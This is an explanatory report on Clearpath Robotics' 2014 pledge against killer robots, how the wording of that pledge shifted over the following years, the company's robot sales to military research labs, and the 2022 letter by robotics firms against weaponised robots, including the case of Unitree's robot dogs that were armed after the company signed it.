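# Clearpath Robotics: its pledge against killer robots and its sales to military researchers

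## What did Clearpath promise in 2014, and what did it leave itself free to do?

Clearpath Robotics is a Canadian company in Kitchener, Ontario, that makes mobile robots, mostly for researchers. Rockwell Automation, a US industrial automation company, has owned it since 2023. On 13 August 2014, Clearpath became the first robotics company to pledge not to build "killer robots", meaning weapons that take lethal action without a person making the final decision. It said at the same time that it would keep working for its military customers. The pledge was made in an open letter from Ryan Gariepy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, and a short company statement. Gariepy restated it several times over the next three years, and the versions differ in what they cover.

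### The company and the campaign it joined

Gariepy, Matt Rendall, Pat Martinson and Bryan Webb founded Clearpath in 2009 as students of mechatronics, which combines mechanical, electrical and computer engineering. According to the University of Waterloo's *Clearpath Robotics* (2022), the company grew out of the university's robotics team and a final-year project. Hennessey (2014) wrote in *Work Ethic*, on the company's blog, that Rendall's design team had thought of a robotic vehicle to clear land mines. The New Atlantis (2015), a US journal, traced the name Clearpath to that aim.

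Accounts differ on how military Clearpath's beginnings were. Robohub's *Clearpath’s public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014) put military applications "at the heart of the company", citing the minefield robot. In the University of Waterloo's *Made by Waterloo*, Gariepy recalled that the firm went commercial first, with no early venture capital or military funding. Both accounts can be right, since the mine-clearer was a student idea and the business sold tools to researchers. By August 2014, Clearpath had 56 employees and well-established defence customers, including Canada's Department of National Defence and the US Department of Defense. Its other clients included the Canadian Space Agency, Google and MIT.

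The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Clearpath's letter endorsed, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations, some of which had helped win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. At its launch in London in April 2013, the Campaign called for international treaty and national law to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The Campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) gives four main reasons. Robots lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh whether an attack is proportionate. It would be unclear who was responsible for an unlawful killing. States would feel pushed into an arms race, and governments that risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily.

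Debates about such weapons often describe human control in terms of a "loop", and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the usual definitions. With a human *in* the loop, the robot uses force only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, the robot selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, the robot selects and attacks targets without any human input. Human Rights Watch counted out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with on-the-loop weapons whose operators supervise them so little that the override is meaningless.

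The ban that Clearpath endorsed would still allow some armed robots, including today's armed drones. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, classes these drones as human-in-the-loop weapons because a person must command each strike. The two organisations also exempted defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision, such as Israel's Iron Dome.

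### The open letter

Gariepy began by telling "the people against killer robots" that Clearpath supported them. He wrote that the technology could kill indiscriminately and spread fast, and that early prototypes already existed. The full text appears in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014).

He then defined the killer robots he was condemning as lethal autonomous weapons systems, in which "a human does not make the final decision" for the machine to take a potentially lethal action. This definition depends on who makes that decision, regardless of who buys the robot or whether it can drive itself. He rejected definitions that covered any machine developed for military purposes or any machine that acts without human direction. The first would have required Clearpath to drop its defence customers, and the second would have condemned every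 self-driving vehicle it made.

Gariepy conceded that a computer with the right equipment would "possibly" be less prone to rash, stressed decisions under fire, but he raised three objections to killer robots. A robot would not have the moral sense or emotional understanding to resist an inhumane order. Computers would not, in the foreseeable future, be able to make the subjective judgements needed to check that a target is legitimate and that the force is proportionate. He also believed that those who owned such weapons would come to value human life less. He added that self-driving cars, robot caregivers and safer factories can be developed without killer robots, so a ban would not hold up the rest of robotics.

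The objection about judging targets is a forecast that better machines could weaken. The worry about inhumane orders would remain even if robots were perfectly accurate, and might grow, because an accurate and obedient weapon would be useful to a ruler whose own troops would refuse to fire. Human Rights Watch had made much the same point in 2012. The letter omits one of the Campaign's main arguments, about who answers for an unlawful killing, although Gariepy took it up later.

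The letter is short and offers little evidence. Gariepy supplied some in April 2015, at a side event to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The New Atlantis reported that he described a trade-off in robotics between flexibility and predictability, and that he feared military needs would push designers towards flexibility. He cited recent findings that neural networks that scored very well at recognising objects could mistake uniform patterns for familiar things, or fail to recognise a picture after changes too small for a person to see. He also pointed out that the components were cheap, which implied that somebody could make such weapons in very large numbers.

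Gariepy wrote in the letter that Clearpath would continue to support its military clients and supply them with autonomous systems, "especially in areas with direct civilian applications". He named logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue as such areas. The word "especially" indicates a preference for these but does not limit the company to them.

In the text, Gariepy called the development of killer robots unwise and unethical, asked for an international ban, and urged others to look for business elsewhere, but the text contains no promise by Clearpath not to build them. The company made that promise in its accompanying words, which the Campaign quoted: Clearpath had "vouched to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop".

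### What the definition lets through

An armed robot that a soldier fires by remote control passes the test, because a person makes the final decision. Such machines already existed in 2014. A sceptical Vice report on the pledge mentioned Syrian rebels rigging up remote-controlled machine guns and US Army Rangers about to receive their own. Gariepy did not write that Clearpath would build one, but the letter did not rule it out.

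The letter expressly allows reconnaissance. An unarmed scout robot may find a person or a vehicle and send the position to a gun crew, who then decide to fire. Under the letter's definition, neither the robot nor the gun is a killer robot, no matter how much the crew relied on the robot's report.

It is less clear whether the letter rules out weapons with a human on the loop, where an operator watches a machine choose its target and lets the attack go ahead. If letting it go ahead counts as making the final decision, Clearpath could have built such a weapon. If the operator has to actively approve the attack, the letter condemns more than the Campaign's ban would have. The company's phrase about removing humans from the loop suggests the permissive reading, though an overseer with a fraction of a second to react is hardly in the loop in any useful sense. *Ethical Robot Companies*, a HuffPost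 comment piece that welcomed the pledge, predicted a "slippery slope" on this point, with lawyers and policymakers arguing over whether a robot that reacts faster than any person can approve is autonomous or just fast.

Clearpath drew its line roughly where campaigners had already drawn theirs, so it would be unfair to treat all of this as the company's own loophole. Before Clearpath made its pledge, Human Rights Watch had said that its proposed ban would not cover all autonomous robotics technology, or even all autonomous weapons, and had left remotely commanded weapons outside the ban.

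### Broader versions of the promise

Within a week of the letter, Gariepy described it to Robohub in much wider terms, saying that Clearpath did not build "lethal weapons systems" and did not believe that anybody should. Taken literally, this covers remotely fired guns and even rifles. It is probably shorthand, since he was summarising a letter about autonomous weapons. That reading also fits Scott's *Q&A*, an April 2026 interview in which he said that he supported even weaponised military robots "to some degree".

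Two other versions look more deliberate. On 21 October 2014 Gariepy spoke at a side event of the UN General Assembly in New York, alongside the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and before delegates from more than two dozen countries. He said, according to Clearpath Robotics (2014), that the company had committed itself not to pursue the development of lethal autonomous weapons "at all", nor "any opportunities brought to us by others which might encourage their developments". In 2015, *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, Morley's interview for *Arms Control Today*, described a company policy, dating from 2014, of refusing "any work related to the building of robotics" for lethal autonomous systems.

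These cover much more than manufacturing. A contractor that wrote only the navigation software for somebody else's autonomous weapon could claim that it had not manufactured a weapon, but its work would still be related to one. The October wording is broader still and harder to apply, because much ordinary research on autonomous driving might "encourage" a weapons programme that nobody in the laboratory has in mind. Neither version covers armed robots under human control.

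Gariepy does not seem to have wanted a tighter rule. When the New Atlantis reporter asked him about borderline cases in Geneva, he replied that a private entrepreneur did not have to settle them in advance: "I can change my mind, or decide as the situation arises." He wanted a law to settle them. Until there was one, the scope of the pledge depended a good deal on the judgement of the people running Clearpath.

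### How the company decided, and what it risked

The decision took more than a year. Gariepy told Robohub that Clearpath had followed the issue since April 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on it. Just before Christmas 2013, the staff spent a Friday afternoon debating lethal autonomous weapons. Clearpath then polled its employees to find out whether they agreed, and drafted the statement afterward. Robohub presented the outcome as the wish of the company's 56 employees but gave no figures from the poll.

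Gariepy called the statement a risk. He wrote that a company that builds robots for militaries had "more to lose than others might" by asking governments to close off whole lines of research. Paul Hannon, the director of Mines Action Canada, a member of the Campaign, thought the step was harder for a Canadian company than for an American one. He told Robohub that Canadian firms need foreign partners to get research money, because so much of it comes from the United States, and that a principled stand could put those partners off. In 2015 Gariepy still expected "a partial loss in military contracts at some point".

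The New Atlantis reporter doubted that Clearpath had more to lose than to gain from the declaration. It had brought free publicity, and Gariepy admitted that it had helped him recruit first-rate engineers who wanted a clear conscience. The reporter argued that technology now flowed mostly from civilian industry to the military, so a robotics company depended less on defence money than it would have during the Cold War. Gariepy also told Morley that the military was no longer the main force behind robotics research and that private industry was quickly taking over. He said he had not expected the interest from job applicants, which suggests that recruitment was not the motive.

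The doubt looks well founded. Clearpath gave up what its statement called "potential future revenue", but in these interviews Gariepy never named a contract that the company had refused or lost. The company had about 80 employees by April 2015 and 100 later that year. It might have grown more with weapons work, so this growth doesn't prove that the pledge cost it nothing. But in August 2017 it still listed the military among the markets it served (Clearpath Robotics, 2017).

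Gariepy came closest to describing a real loss at a public talk in Waterloo in November 2018, reported by Communitech, a local technology organisation. He said that militaries and defence firms that wanted robots for automated weapons tended to "self-select" and stay away because they knew Clearpath would give them no support or follow-up contracts. Clearpath had already ruled out those customers in its pledge. It would have lost further business if buyers with permitted projects had taken offence and gone elsewhere, but he mentioned no such buyers.

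### The founders' letter of 2017

Clearpath was the only company to have formally called for a ban until August 2017, when 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter to the governments negotiating at the UN. Gariepy was the first to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). He repeated what he had said in 2014, that developing such weapons was "unwise, unethical and should be banned".

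The new letter was a weaker commitment than Clearpath's own. In its full text, in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, no company promises to refrain from anything. The word "ban" does not appear in it either, though the organisers used it freely in their publicity. The founders warned that others might repurpose their technology for weapons, and implored governments to find "a way to protect us all from these dangers".

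Gariepy was more specific when, speaking in a personal capacity, he told IEEE Spectrum how a ban might work. He wanted fail-safes that an outsider could audit, so that investigators could trace a lethal action to the person who had authorised it. His 2014 letter had not made this argument about accountability. He also saw a problem with the idea of authorisation, because a person who approves an attack by an autonomous system might be approving the release of a single weapon or the pursuit of a target for a set length of time. In the second case, a human has made a decision, perhaps even the final one, but the machine still chooses when to fire. Gariepy had also not found a feature that separates fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones and that a third party could easily check, although the definition in his letter depends on that difference.

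## What did military researchers buy, and what did they use it for?

Before Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023, military researchers used its robots mainly to study how a vehicle can find its own way across rough ground. The best-documented customer is the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL), which commissioned one of Clearpath's robots and taught another to stay under cover as it travels. Other military buyers wanted a robot base for medical research, or warehouse robots to test.

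### Why a laboratory buys a ready-made robot

Most of these robots were research platforms. The buyer gets a base with motors, power, a computer and somewhere to mount equipment, then adds the sensors, tools and software for its own experiment. Clearpath's best-known example is the Husky, a wheeled unmanned ground vehicle that civilian laboratories also use. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Husky* lists stereo cameras, laser scanners, satellite positioning and robot arms among the equipment that researchers can attach to the institute's six Huskies. In May 2021 the institute tested a heavily modified one at the Joint European Torus, a nuclear fusion experiment, where it measured radiation at fixed points and drove itself back to base hours later.

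Researchers choose the Husky in large part for how much it can carry. In the final of an underground exploration contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Team CoSTAR relied on the Husky and on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. According to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), these two could carry more and run longer than the team's other robots, so the team gave them the most sensors, the largest radios and the most powerful computers, and sent them ahead of the others.

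The Husky's other attraction is that it runs the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for controlling robots. Clearpath Robotics' *Husky Used in Army's Autonomous Outdoor Terrain Classification* reports that David Baran, who led a team at ARL, needed a robot that could carry all his computers, sensors and batteries. It adds that ROS saved his team from writing the programs that operate motors and sensors, so they could start testing their own algorithm almost at once. This is a seller's account, but an Army medical laboratory later gave similar reasons for wanting a Husky.

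### Jackal, a robot designed for the Army

Besides selling ARL finished robots, Clearpath designed one for it. On 15 September 2014, a month after the pledge, the company introduced a small outdoor vehicle called Jackal (Robohub, *Clearpath introduces Jackal, their new unmanned ground vehicle*, 2014). Clearpath wrote in the announcement that ARL had contracted it earlier that year to design "an affordable, portable research platform for outdoor use". ARL staff commented on Jackal's performance and capabilities during development, and Clearpath then put the robot on general sale. The company was almost certainly working on Jackal for the Army when it published the pledge.

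Jackal came with a GPS receiver, a computer and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. It had a weatherproof metal body and a top plate where buyers could mount equipment. Its software recognised Clearpath's standard sensor packages when the robot started up. Clearpath gave no payload weight in the announcement and mentioned no weapon or combat role.

### Recognising a path

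Baran's team used two Huskies to work on how a robot can tell a path from the grass beside it, a basic problem in outdoor driving. Each robot carried two small computers, a high-resolution camera and a laser scanner for avoiding obstacles. Baran wanted a robot that would stay on a pavement or trail even when cutting across a field was shorter.

To train a robot to recognise terrain, people usually outline each region of many pictures by hand and label it. Baran's method first sorted similar-looking patches into clusters, so that a person could label a whole cluster at once. One Husky ran software trained the usual way and the other ran software trained with Baran's method, so the team could check whether the quicker training caused errors that mattered. Clearpath Robotics (2015) claimed that the Husky could now distinguish terrain "with no human input", but a person still had to label the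 clusters. Clearpath published no error rates, so its account does not show how well the method worked.

### Teaching a Husky to take cover

ARL and Carnegie Mellon University went on to teach a Husky to choose a route as well as recognise the ground. *Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2018) describes a way to do this from a few examples. The same three researchers published a fuller account with more experiments in 2022, under nearly the same title.

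A person first drives the Husky by remote control along routes that show the desired behaviour. Meanwhile, the robot builds a map divided into small squares. It uses its laser scanner to mark obstacles, and its cameras and a trained classifier to mark which squares are road and which are grass. Blurred copies of this map record how close each square is to obstacles, road or grass.

An algorithm then works out what the driver seems to have preferred. This is called inverse optimal control because it infers the goal from good routes, whereas ordinary optimal control finds the best route for a given goal. Each square *s* gets a reward R(*s*) = θ·φ(*s*), where φ(*s*) lists the square's features and θ holds a weight for each feature. The model assumes that the probability of a driver choosing a route is proportional to exp(R), where R is the route's total reward. Starting from random weights,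 the algorithm compares the features along the demonstrated routes with those the model predicts, and adjusts θ until the two match as closely as possible. It assumes no preferences beyond those needed to match the examples, which is why Wigness and colleagues thought it could work with so few examples.

When the robot later gets a destination, it scores the new map with the learned weights and looks for the route with the highest reward, so nobody has to write a rule such as "keep to the edge of the road".

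The researchers compared this method with a standard route planner that considered obstacles but not terrain. On each test route, a person first drove the robot as it was supposed to travel. The researchers then measured the average distance from each point on the robot's path to the nearest point on the human's, with a lower figure meaning a closer imitation. The routes were about 60 to 250 metres long, and most got four trials.

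The first behaviour was to drive on the road but close to the grass, out of the way of larger vehicles. The robot learned it from six demonstrations at a wooded road junction. The main test was in a military-style mock village with small buildings and dirt roads, where the robot had not trained for this behaviour. On eight of nine routes, it stayed closer to the human's path than the standard planner did. Its average distance from that path was 1.1 to 4.2 metres, depending on the route, compared with 1.5 to 5.9 metres for the planner. The ninth route had a narrower road with less grass beside it, and in one trial the robot left the road.

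These figures are somewhat uncertain because the robot's GPS drifted by up to 2 or 3 metres near buildings, which is more than most of the differences between the two methods. The team corrected for this by lining up the start of each track with a surveyed point.

The second behaviour was "covert" travel, the researchers' term for keeping close to buildings and away from open areas such as roads. The robot needed only four new demonstrations, and the team collected them, retrained it and tested it within the last few hours of fieldwork. On the one route tested, the Husky stayed an average of 1.4 metres from the human's path, compared with 5.2 metres for the standard planner. This gap is much larger than before, but the standard planner was not set up to travel covertly. The researchers measured how well the robot copied its driver, not whether an observer could see it.

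In the extended article, Wigness and colleagues also gave the robot a map of places that might contain explosives. After 12 demonstrations, it learned to leave the road to avoid these places and then return to the roadside. They also tried retraining the robot during a mission. A soldier could take over with a game controller, show the robot a better route and hand back control. The robot then updated its weights in at most 30 seconds. In one such test, the robot drove onto the grass after three demonstrations but followed the road edge correctly after a fourth.

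The 2018 paper's abstract gives disaster recovery as its example of where such a robot would be useful. The Army's press release, *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for soldiers* (Brady, 2018), put more emphasis on military uses. It quoted Wigness saying that robots could investigate dangerous situations first and so keep soldiers further from harm. Her co-author John Rogers said that the ability of the Next Generation Combat Vehicle, a planned Army vehicle, to manoeuvre by itself would "enable powerful new tactics while removing risk to the Soldier". Both purposes are plausible, since a robot that learns quickly in unfamiliar surroundings would be useful after a hurricane and in a battle, although hiding behind buildings has fewer obvious uses in disaster relief.

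### The wider Army programme

The money for this work came through the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a ten-year programme that ended in 2019. Its members included ARL, universities, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and two defence contractors, General Dynamics Land Systems and QinetiQ North America. The U.S. Army's *Army research tackles tough terrain for Soldier-robot teams* (2019) does not list Clearpath as a member, but Clearpath's Husky was one of the robots the alliance planned to show at its final demonstration.

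That Husky was supposed to switch between several ways of driving. Near pedestrians, it would follow social conventions. If it detected signs of danger nearby, "like a weapon", Wigness said, it could switch to moving covertly. The robot would identify a threat and respond without an order, but only by taking another route.

The Army wanted to take this further with the Warthog, Clearpath's larger amphibious vehicle. In July 2020 ARL and the University of Texas at Austin began a three-year project on robots that learn from soldiers and estimate how reliably they can repeat what they have learned. In one Army researcher's example, a soldier would steer a loaded robot across a river in friendly territory until it could cross another river by itself on a mission. According to ARL's *Army Robots Get Driver Education for Difficult Tasks* (2020), the researchers expected to move from simulation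 to a Warthog by mid-2022. It is unclear whether they did.

### What the purchase records show

Procurement notices point to several more buyers, but most announce only that an agency intends to buy from Clearpath without competition, and don't confirm that the sale went ahead or that a robot arrived. The earliest, in SAM Daily (2016), a service that republishes US government notices, named Clearpath as the intended supplier. Its reference number begins with the same code as ARL's 2023 notice on HigherGov's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* page, so the buyer was probably ARL. SAM Daily (2017), however, recorded a US$142,950 award to Clearpath from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps' construction research laboratory later sought two Warthogs with laser scanners, cameras and tracks (SAM Daily, 2020).

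The Army's telemedicine research centre gave the clearest account of why it wanted a robot. SAM Daily's *Notice of Intent* (2021) describes a "Virtual Hospital" in which machines would help monitor patients, give fluids and medication, and run ventilators, both near the front and in emergencies at home. The centre wanted a Husky with a bigger battery, a plate for robot arms and two computers. The Navy's supply command wanted two OTTO 100s, Clearpath's warehouse robots, for testing and a demonstration in August 2021, according to SAM Daily's *Sole Source Clearpath Robotics Otto 100 Robot* (2021).

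The largest contract with a known price came from Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the Canadian military's research agency. Clearpath won it through open bidding decided on lowest price, according to the CanadaBuys notice *W7701-227516 Agile Robotic Platform*. The notice doesn't state the platform's purpose or model, so it is unknown whether Clearpath built the platform or supplied another company's.

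The last purchase notice before the takeover was ARL's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* (2023). The laboratory wanted a Husky base with a stronger drive, a battery, a computer and a graphics processor, delivered to Maryland by 10 January 2024.

| Date | Buyer | Item | Type of record and price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Probably ARL | Goods or services from Clearpath | Notice of intent | SAM Daily |
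| 27 September 2017 | US Army Corps of Engineers | Classed as general-purpose machinery | Award, US$142,950 | SAM Daily |
| Early 2020 | US Army Corps of Engineers | Two Warthogs, option on two more | Notice of intent | SAM Daily |
| April 2021 | US Navy supply command | Two OTTO 100s | Sole-source solicitation | SAM Daily |
| June 2021 | US Army telemedicine centre | Husky | Notice of intent | SAM Daily |
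| June 2022 to June 2024 | DRDC | "Agile robotic platform" | Contract, CAD 338,988.84 | CanadaBuys |
| August 2023 | ARL | Husky base | Notice of intent | *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* |

The list must be incomplete, because Gariepy told Morley in 2015 that Clearpath worked with the research arms of the US Navy, Army and Air Force, and the list includes no Air Force purchases.

### Whether these uses fit the pledge

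None of these American and Canadian records shows a Clearpath robot carrying a weapon or choosing a target. When the US Army's armaments research centre developed weapons for ground robots, it used another vehicle, a remotely operated Ripsaw. The U.S. Army's *Remote lethality* reports that this work culminated in a gunnery experiment with an unmanned vehicle at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in November 2013. The centre also worked with government and industry partners to arm ground robots. The lack of a Clearpath example is only weak evidence that none exists, because armies can keep such projects secret and other countries may have bought robots for purposes these records do not cover.

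All the documented uses pass the 2014 letter's test of who makes the final decision to use lethal force. Recognising a path and driving around a suspected bomb are not lethal actions. Moving goods is logistics, which the letter named as acceptable, and the hospital research has an obvious civilian use. Nobody can apply the test to purchases whose purpose is unknown, such as the DRDC contract.

Covert travel is also consistent with the pledge, since the letter allowed reconnaissance, but it is further from the "direct civilian applications" that Clearpath said it preferred. The Husky that reacts to weapons comes closest to breaking the pledge. Software that recognises weapons could also help a machine pick a target, although the Army described using it only to make the robot hide.

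Gariepy's broader promises are harder to reconcile with the combat vehicle that Rogers had in mind. In Geneva in 2015, a reporter for The New Atlantis asked Gariepy whether he would work on the navigation of an autonomous tank if somebody else handled the fire controls. He said no, because the tank would still be a lethal autonomous weapon. ARL was using a Clearpath robot to develop navigation for a combat vehicle, but Rogers did not say that this vehicle would fire by itself. ARL and Carnegie Mellon developed the navigation method, and Clearpath supplied the robot they tested it on. On the strictest reading of Gariepy's October 2014 promise, even supplying the robot might count as encouraging autonomous weapons, but so would almost any sale of a self-driving robot to an army.

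## Can a maker of general-purpose robots keep them out of weapons?

A maker can only partly keep its robots out of weapons. Clearpath can refuse to build or service an armed robot, and it can ask buyers what they plan to do. It cannot stop an owner from fitting a gun later, or strangers from using published research and free software in weapons. In October 2022 it signed a second promise with five other organisations, which covers more kinds of weapon than the 2014 pledge. Soldiers have since put guns on robots made by another signatory, Unitree Robotics of China.

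### The dual-use objection

A robot that surveys crops and an armed ground vehicle both have to work out where they are, recognise the ground ahead, steer round obstacles and carry equipment on a mounting plate. Somebody could replace the crop camera with a gun and leave much of the rest unchanged. On this argument, a company that refuses to build armed robots but sells general-purpose ones has already developed most of what an armed robot needs.

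The seller also rarely sees what becomes of the robot. A buyer can change plans, fit different equipment or resell the robot years later.

Methods spread even more easily than machines, because researchers publish them. Early in his career, the American computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers studied cognitive maps, the mental pictures of a place that people use to find their way. DARPA funded him for a year during this period. According to the encyclopedia article *Benjamin Kuipers*, he found that the main interest in this work came from military agencies that wanted to build intelligent cruise missiles.

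In a more recent example, Martina (2026) reported in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that Unitree had based its most successful robot dogs on advances in four-legged movement that ARL and other US military programmes had funded. His sources were three researchers from the project and a former US defence technology official. Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot on exercise with Chinese troops. If the sources are right, the US Army's funding of research on walking robots helped a rival army get its robot dogs.

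In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, the roboticist Righetti and the arms researcher Boulanin (2026) report that Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, open-source flight software, in drones that explode on their targets. The Islamic State has also used commercial drones and open-source software for attacks in the Middle East. But Righetti and Boulanin consider some robotics work more dangerous than other work. Flight software is ready to misuse and can do harm on a large scale, whereas a theoretical paper would need a lot more engineering before anyone could misuse it. By that measure, the objection applies more strongly to a working Husky than to an article about recognising paths.

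A remark by Gariepy himself supports the objection. Fast Company's *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot* (2014) quotes him on how soon there could be weapons that decide for themselves when and where to fire: "We can do it right now, with parts I bought off the Internet." If so, Clearpath could keep its own robots out of such weapons but could not stop others from building them. An arms maker also wouldn't need a Husky, so each one Clearpath sold would have added little to the danger. Gariepy was saying that such a weapon could be built, though he doubted that it would choose its targets well.

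### What an open-source licence can forbid

Clearpath's research robots run ROS, which is released under permissive licences. These let anyone use, change and share the code under light conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. Users don't have to say who they are or what they want the code for.

Open Robotics, which maintained ROS and also signed the 2022 letter, admitted in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* that its licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of its technology in weapons. It could withhold only its own expertise and labour, and it promised to do so. Military developers already have ROS-M, a military offshoot of ROS.

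The present ROS licences cannot exclude military users, but Righetti and Boulanin suggest that developers write terms of use that forbid certain applications. A breach would then give developers grounds to cut off access, refuse updates or perhaps sue, although the two researchers concede that the legal basis might be weak. Software under such terms would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source, which does not allow limits on the field of use. Even if ROS adopted new terms, people could generally keep using the copies they already had under the old ones.

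Companies can set more conditions on the machines they sell than on software they release freely. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to weaponise its general-purpose robots. Any robot maker could put such a term in its sales contracts, even if the robot's software is free to all. Enforcing the term against an army, or against someone who bought the robot second-hand, would be much harder.

### Three cases from Geneva

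The New Atlantis reporter put three awkward cases to Gariepy, the first of which was working on navigation for an autonomous tank. "You just admitted it's a lethal autonomous weapon," he replied, "so I won't work on it."

Gariepy's refusal depended on the client mentioning the gun. If the same client had asked only for software to stop a heavy tracked vehicle from running people over, Gariepy would have faced the same engineering job with no reason to turn it down. A company can apply his rule only if the client discloses the weapon or the company finds out about it.

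The other two cases were a drone with a taser that patrols a private estate, and a missile that turns away if it detects a person. The client for the missile would use an algorithm on which Gariepy held a patent. He declined to judge either case. He said he had a business to run and told the people who debate such questions for a living, "You guys think about it, and tell me what to do."

His reluctance is understandable. The 2014 letter covers only "potentially lethal" action, and tasers are sold as non-lethal weapons but sometimes kill. If a small risk of death is enough to meet that description, a drone that fires its taser by itself is a killer robot; otherwise, the letter doesn't cover it.

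The missile software's only effect would be to prevent deaths, and Clearpath might only have to give permission. The letter would allow Clearpath to help if a person chose the target and launched the missile. But if the missile chose its own target, helping would seem to violate the policy Gariepy described to Morley, which was to refuse any work related to such weapons. Clearpath would then avoid any part in the weapon, but people the software might have saved could die.

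Gariepy's preference for deciding case by case until there was a law has some merit, because nobody writing a rule in 2014 would have foreseen every request. But outsiders cannot predict the decisions or check them afterwards, and the people making them also need the sales.

### The 2022 letter, clause by clause

In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Clearpath, Open Robotics, Unitree, Agility Robotics and ANYbotics released a letter against weaponised robots. By then the immediate worry was that amateurs would arm them. Videos of robot dogs with guns strapped to their backs had gone viral, and some of the robots came from companies that then signed the letter, according to The Robot Report. ProcessOnline's *Robotics companies call on policymakers not to allow weaponised robots* (2022) includes the full text.

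The signatories promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or their software, and not to support others in doing so. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics defined weaponisation as adding "any device on the robot that is designed to harm humans", The American Genius reported. This definition applies whether a person or a program fires the weapon.

The letter does not define "advanced-mobility". Four of the six signatories made walking robots, whereas Clearpath's Husky, Jackal and Warthog run on wheels or tracks. Clearpath could argue that the promise never covered these robots, but then its signature would have meant very little. "Support" is also vague. Repairing a robot for an owner who has armed it surely counts as support, but selling an ordinary robot to a weapons laboratory may not.

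In the letter, the companies promised to review what their customers intended to do with the robots, but only "when possible". That condition excuses a company that sells through a dealer or gets a vague answer. The letter sets no standard for the review and does not commit anyone to refuse a sale. A buyer can also lie, which is the same weakness as in Gariepy's answer about the tank.

The signatories promised only to "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk. Righetti and Boulanin list candidates such as software that keeps a machine out of certain areas, monitoring, and protection against tampering. These would suit a finished product better than a research platform, whose buyer expects to reprogram the computer and mount almost anything on top. The robot's base would also have trouble distinguishing a gun from any other load.

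The signatories' promise not to weaponise their own robots has no exemption for governments. They added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws, which refers to technologies that governments already had. The American Genius read this as condoning armed versions of the companies' own robots in the hands of soldiers and police, which goes beyond the text. Task & Purpose, a US military news site, read it more cautiously as leaving the companies open to unarmed military roles such as reconnaissance. It also noted that Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the US military, did not sign.

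If the 2022 letter does cover Clearpath's wheeled robots, the two promises compare as follows.

| Case | 2014 pledge | 2022 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Clearpath robot that shoots people without a human decision | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Clearpath robot with a gun that a soldier fires remotely | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Unarmed Clearpath robot scouting for an army | Allows it | Appears to allow it |
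| Another company's autonomous weapon | Calls for an international ban | Says nothing specific |

The 2022 letter covers a wider range of weapons than the 2014 definition, but it doesn't address who decides to fire, which was the whole point of that definition. Somebody who worries mainly about a guard robot with a rifle will prefer the letter, though it offers much less to people worried about armies letting machines make decisions.

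### Unitree and the armed robot dogs

In May 2024, nineteen months after Unitree signed, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia's army. Unitree's name was clearly visible. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* said the robot appeared to be an off-the-shelf consumer product with a rifle bolted on top.

Unitree says it does not sell to the Chinese military, and it was not known how the army had got the dog, the NZ Herald reported. Duke Huang, the company's marketing manager, told Sky News (2024) that Unitree had known nothing about it. "We can't control how buyers use the dog after they buy it," he said, adding that the company was thinking about how to prohibit military use in future. Unitree had promised to explore safeguards almost two years earlier, so if it was still only thinking about them, it had been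 slow to act. Huang also said the dog needed a person to control its movements. If that was true of the armed dog, it may well have passed the 2014 letter's test even though it was what the 2022 letter was meant to stop.

Sales through resellers make it harder for a manufacturer to keep its robots out of weapons. After Russian media showed a Unitree Go1 robot carrying a rocket launcher, Unitree blamed resellers and said it could not trace the robot, according to the South China Morning Post.

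Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree had promised to review its customers' intentions, that it was buying from Unitree for "weapon science and technology". It is unclear whether Unitree saw the documents, so it may have failed to ask, received a vaguer answer or sold the robot anyway. The purchase may not have involved arming the robot.

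A Chinese army video of April 2025 showed a Unitree Go2 robot dog firing a rifle, and that July two Unitree dogs, one with a rifle and one with a rocket launcher, took part in a training exercise at a college in Chongqing. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reported that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W had appeared in military drills weeks before the company unveiled the model. The military is less likely to have obtained that robot through a dealer, though Unitree could have supplied early units to another customer.

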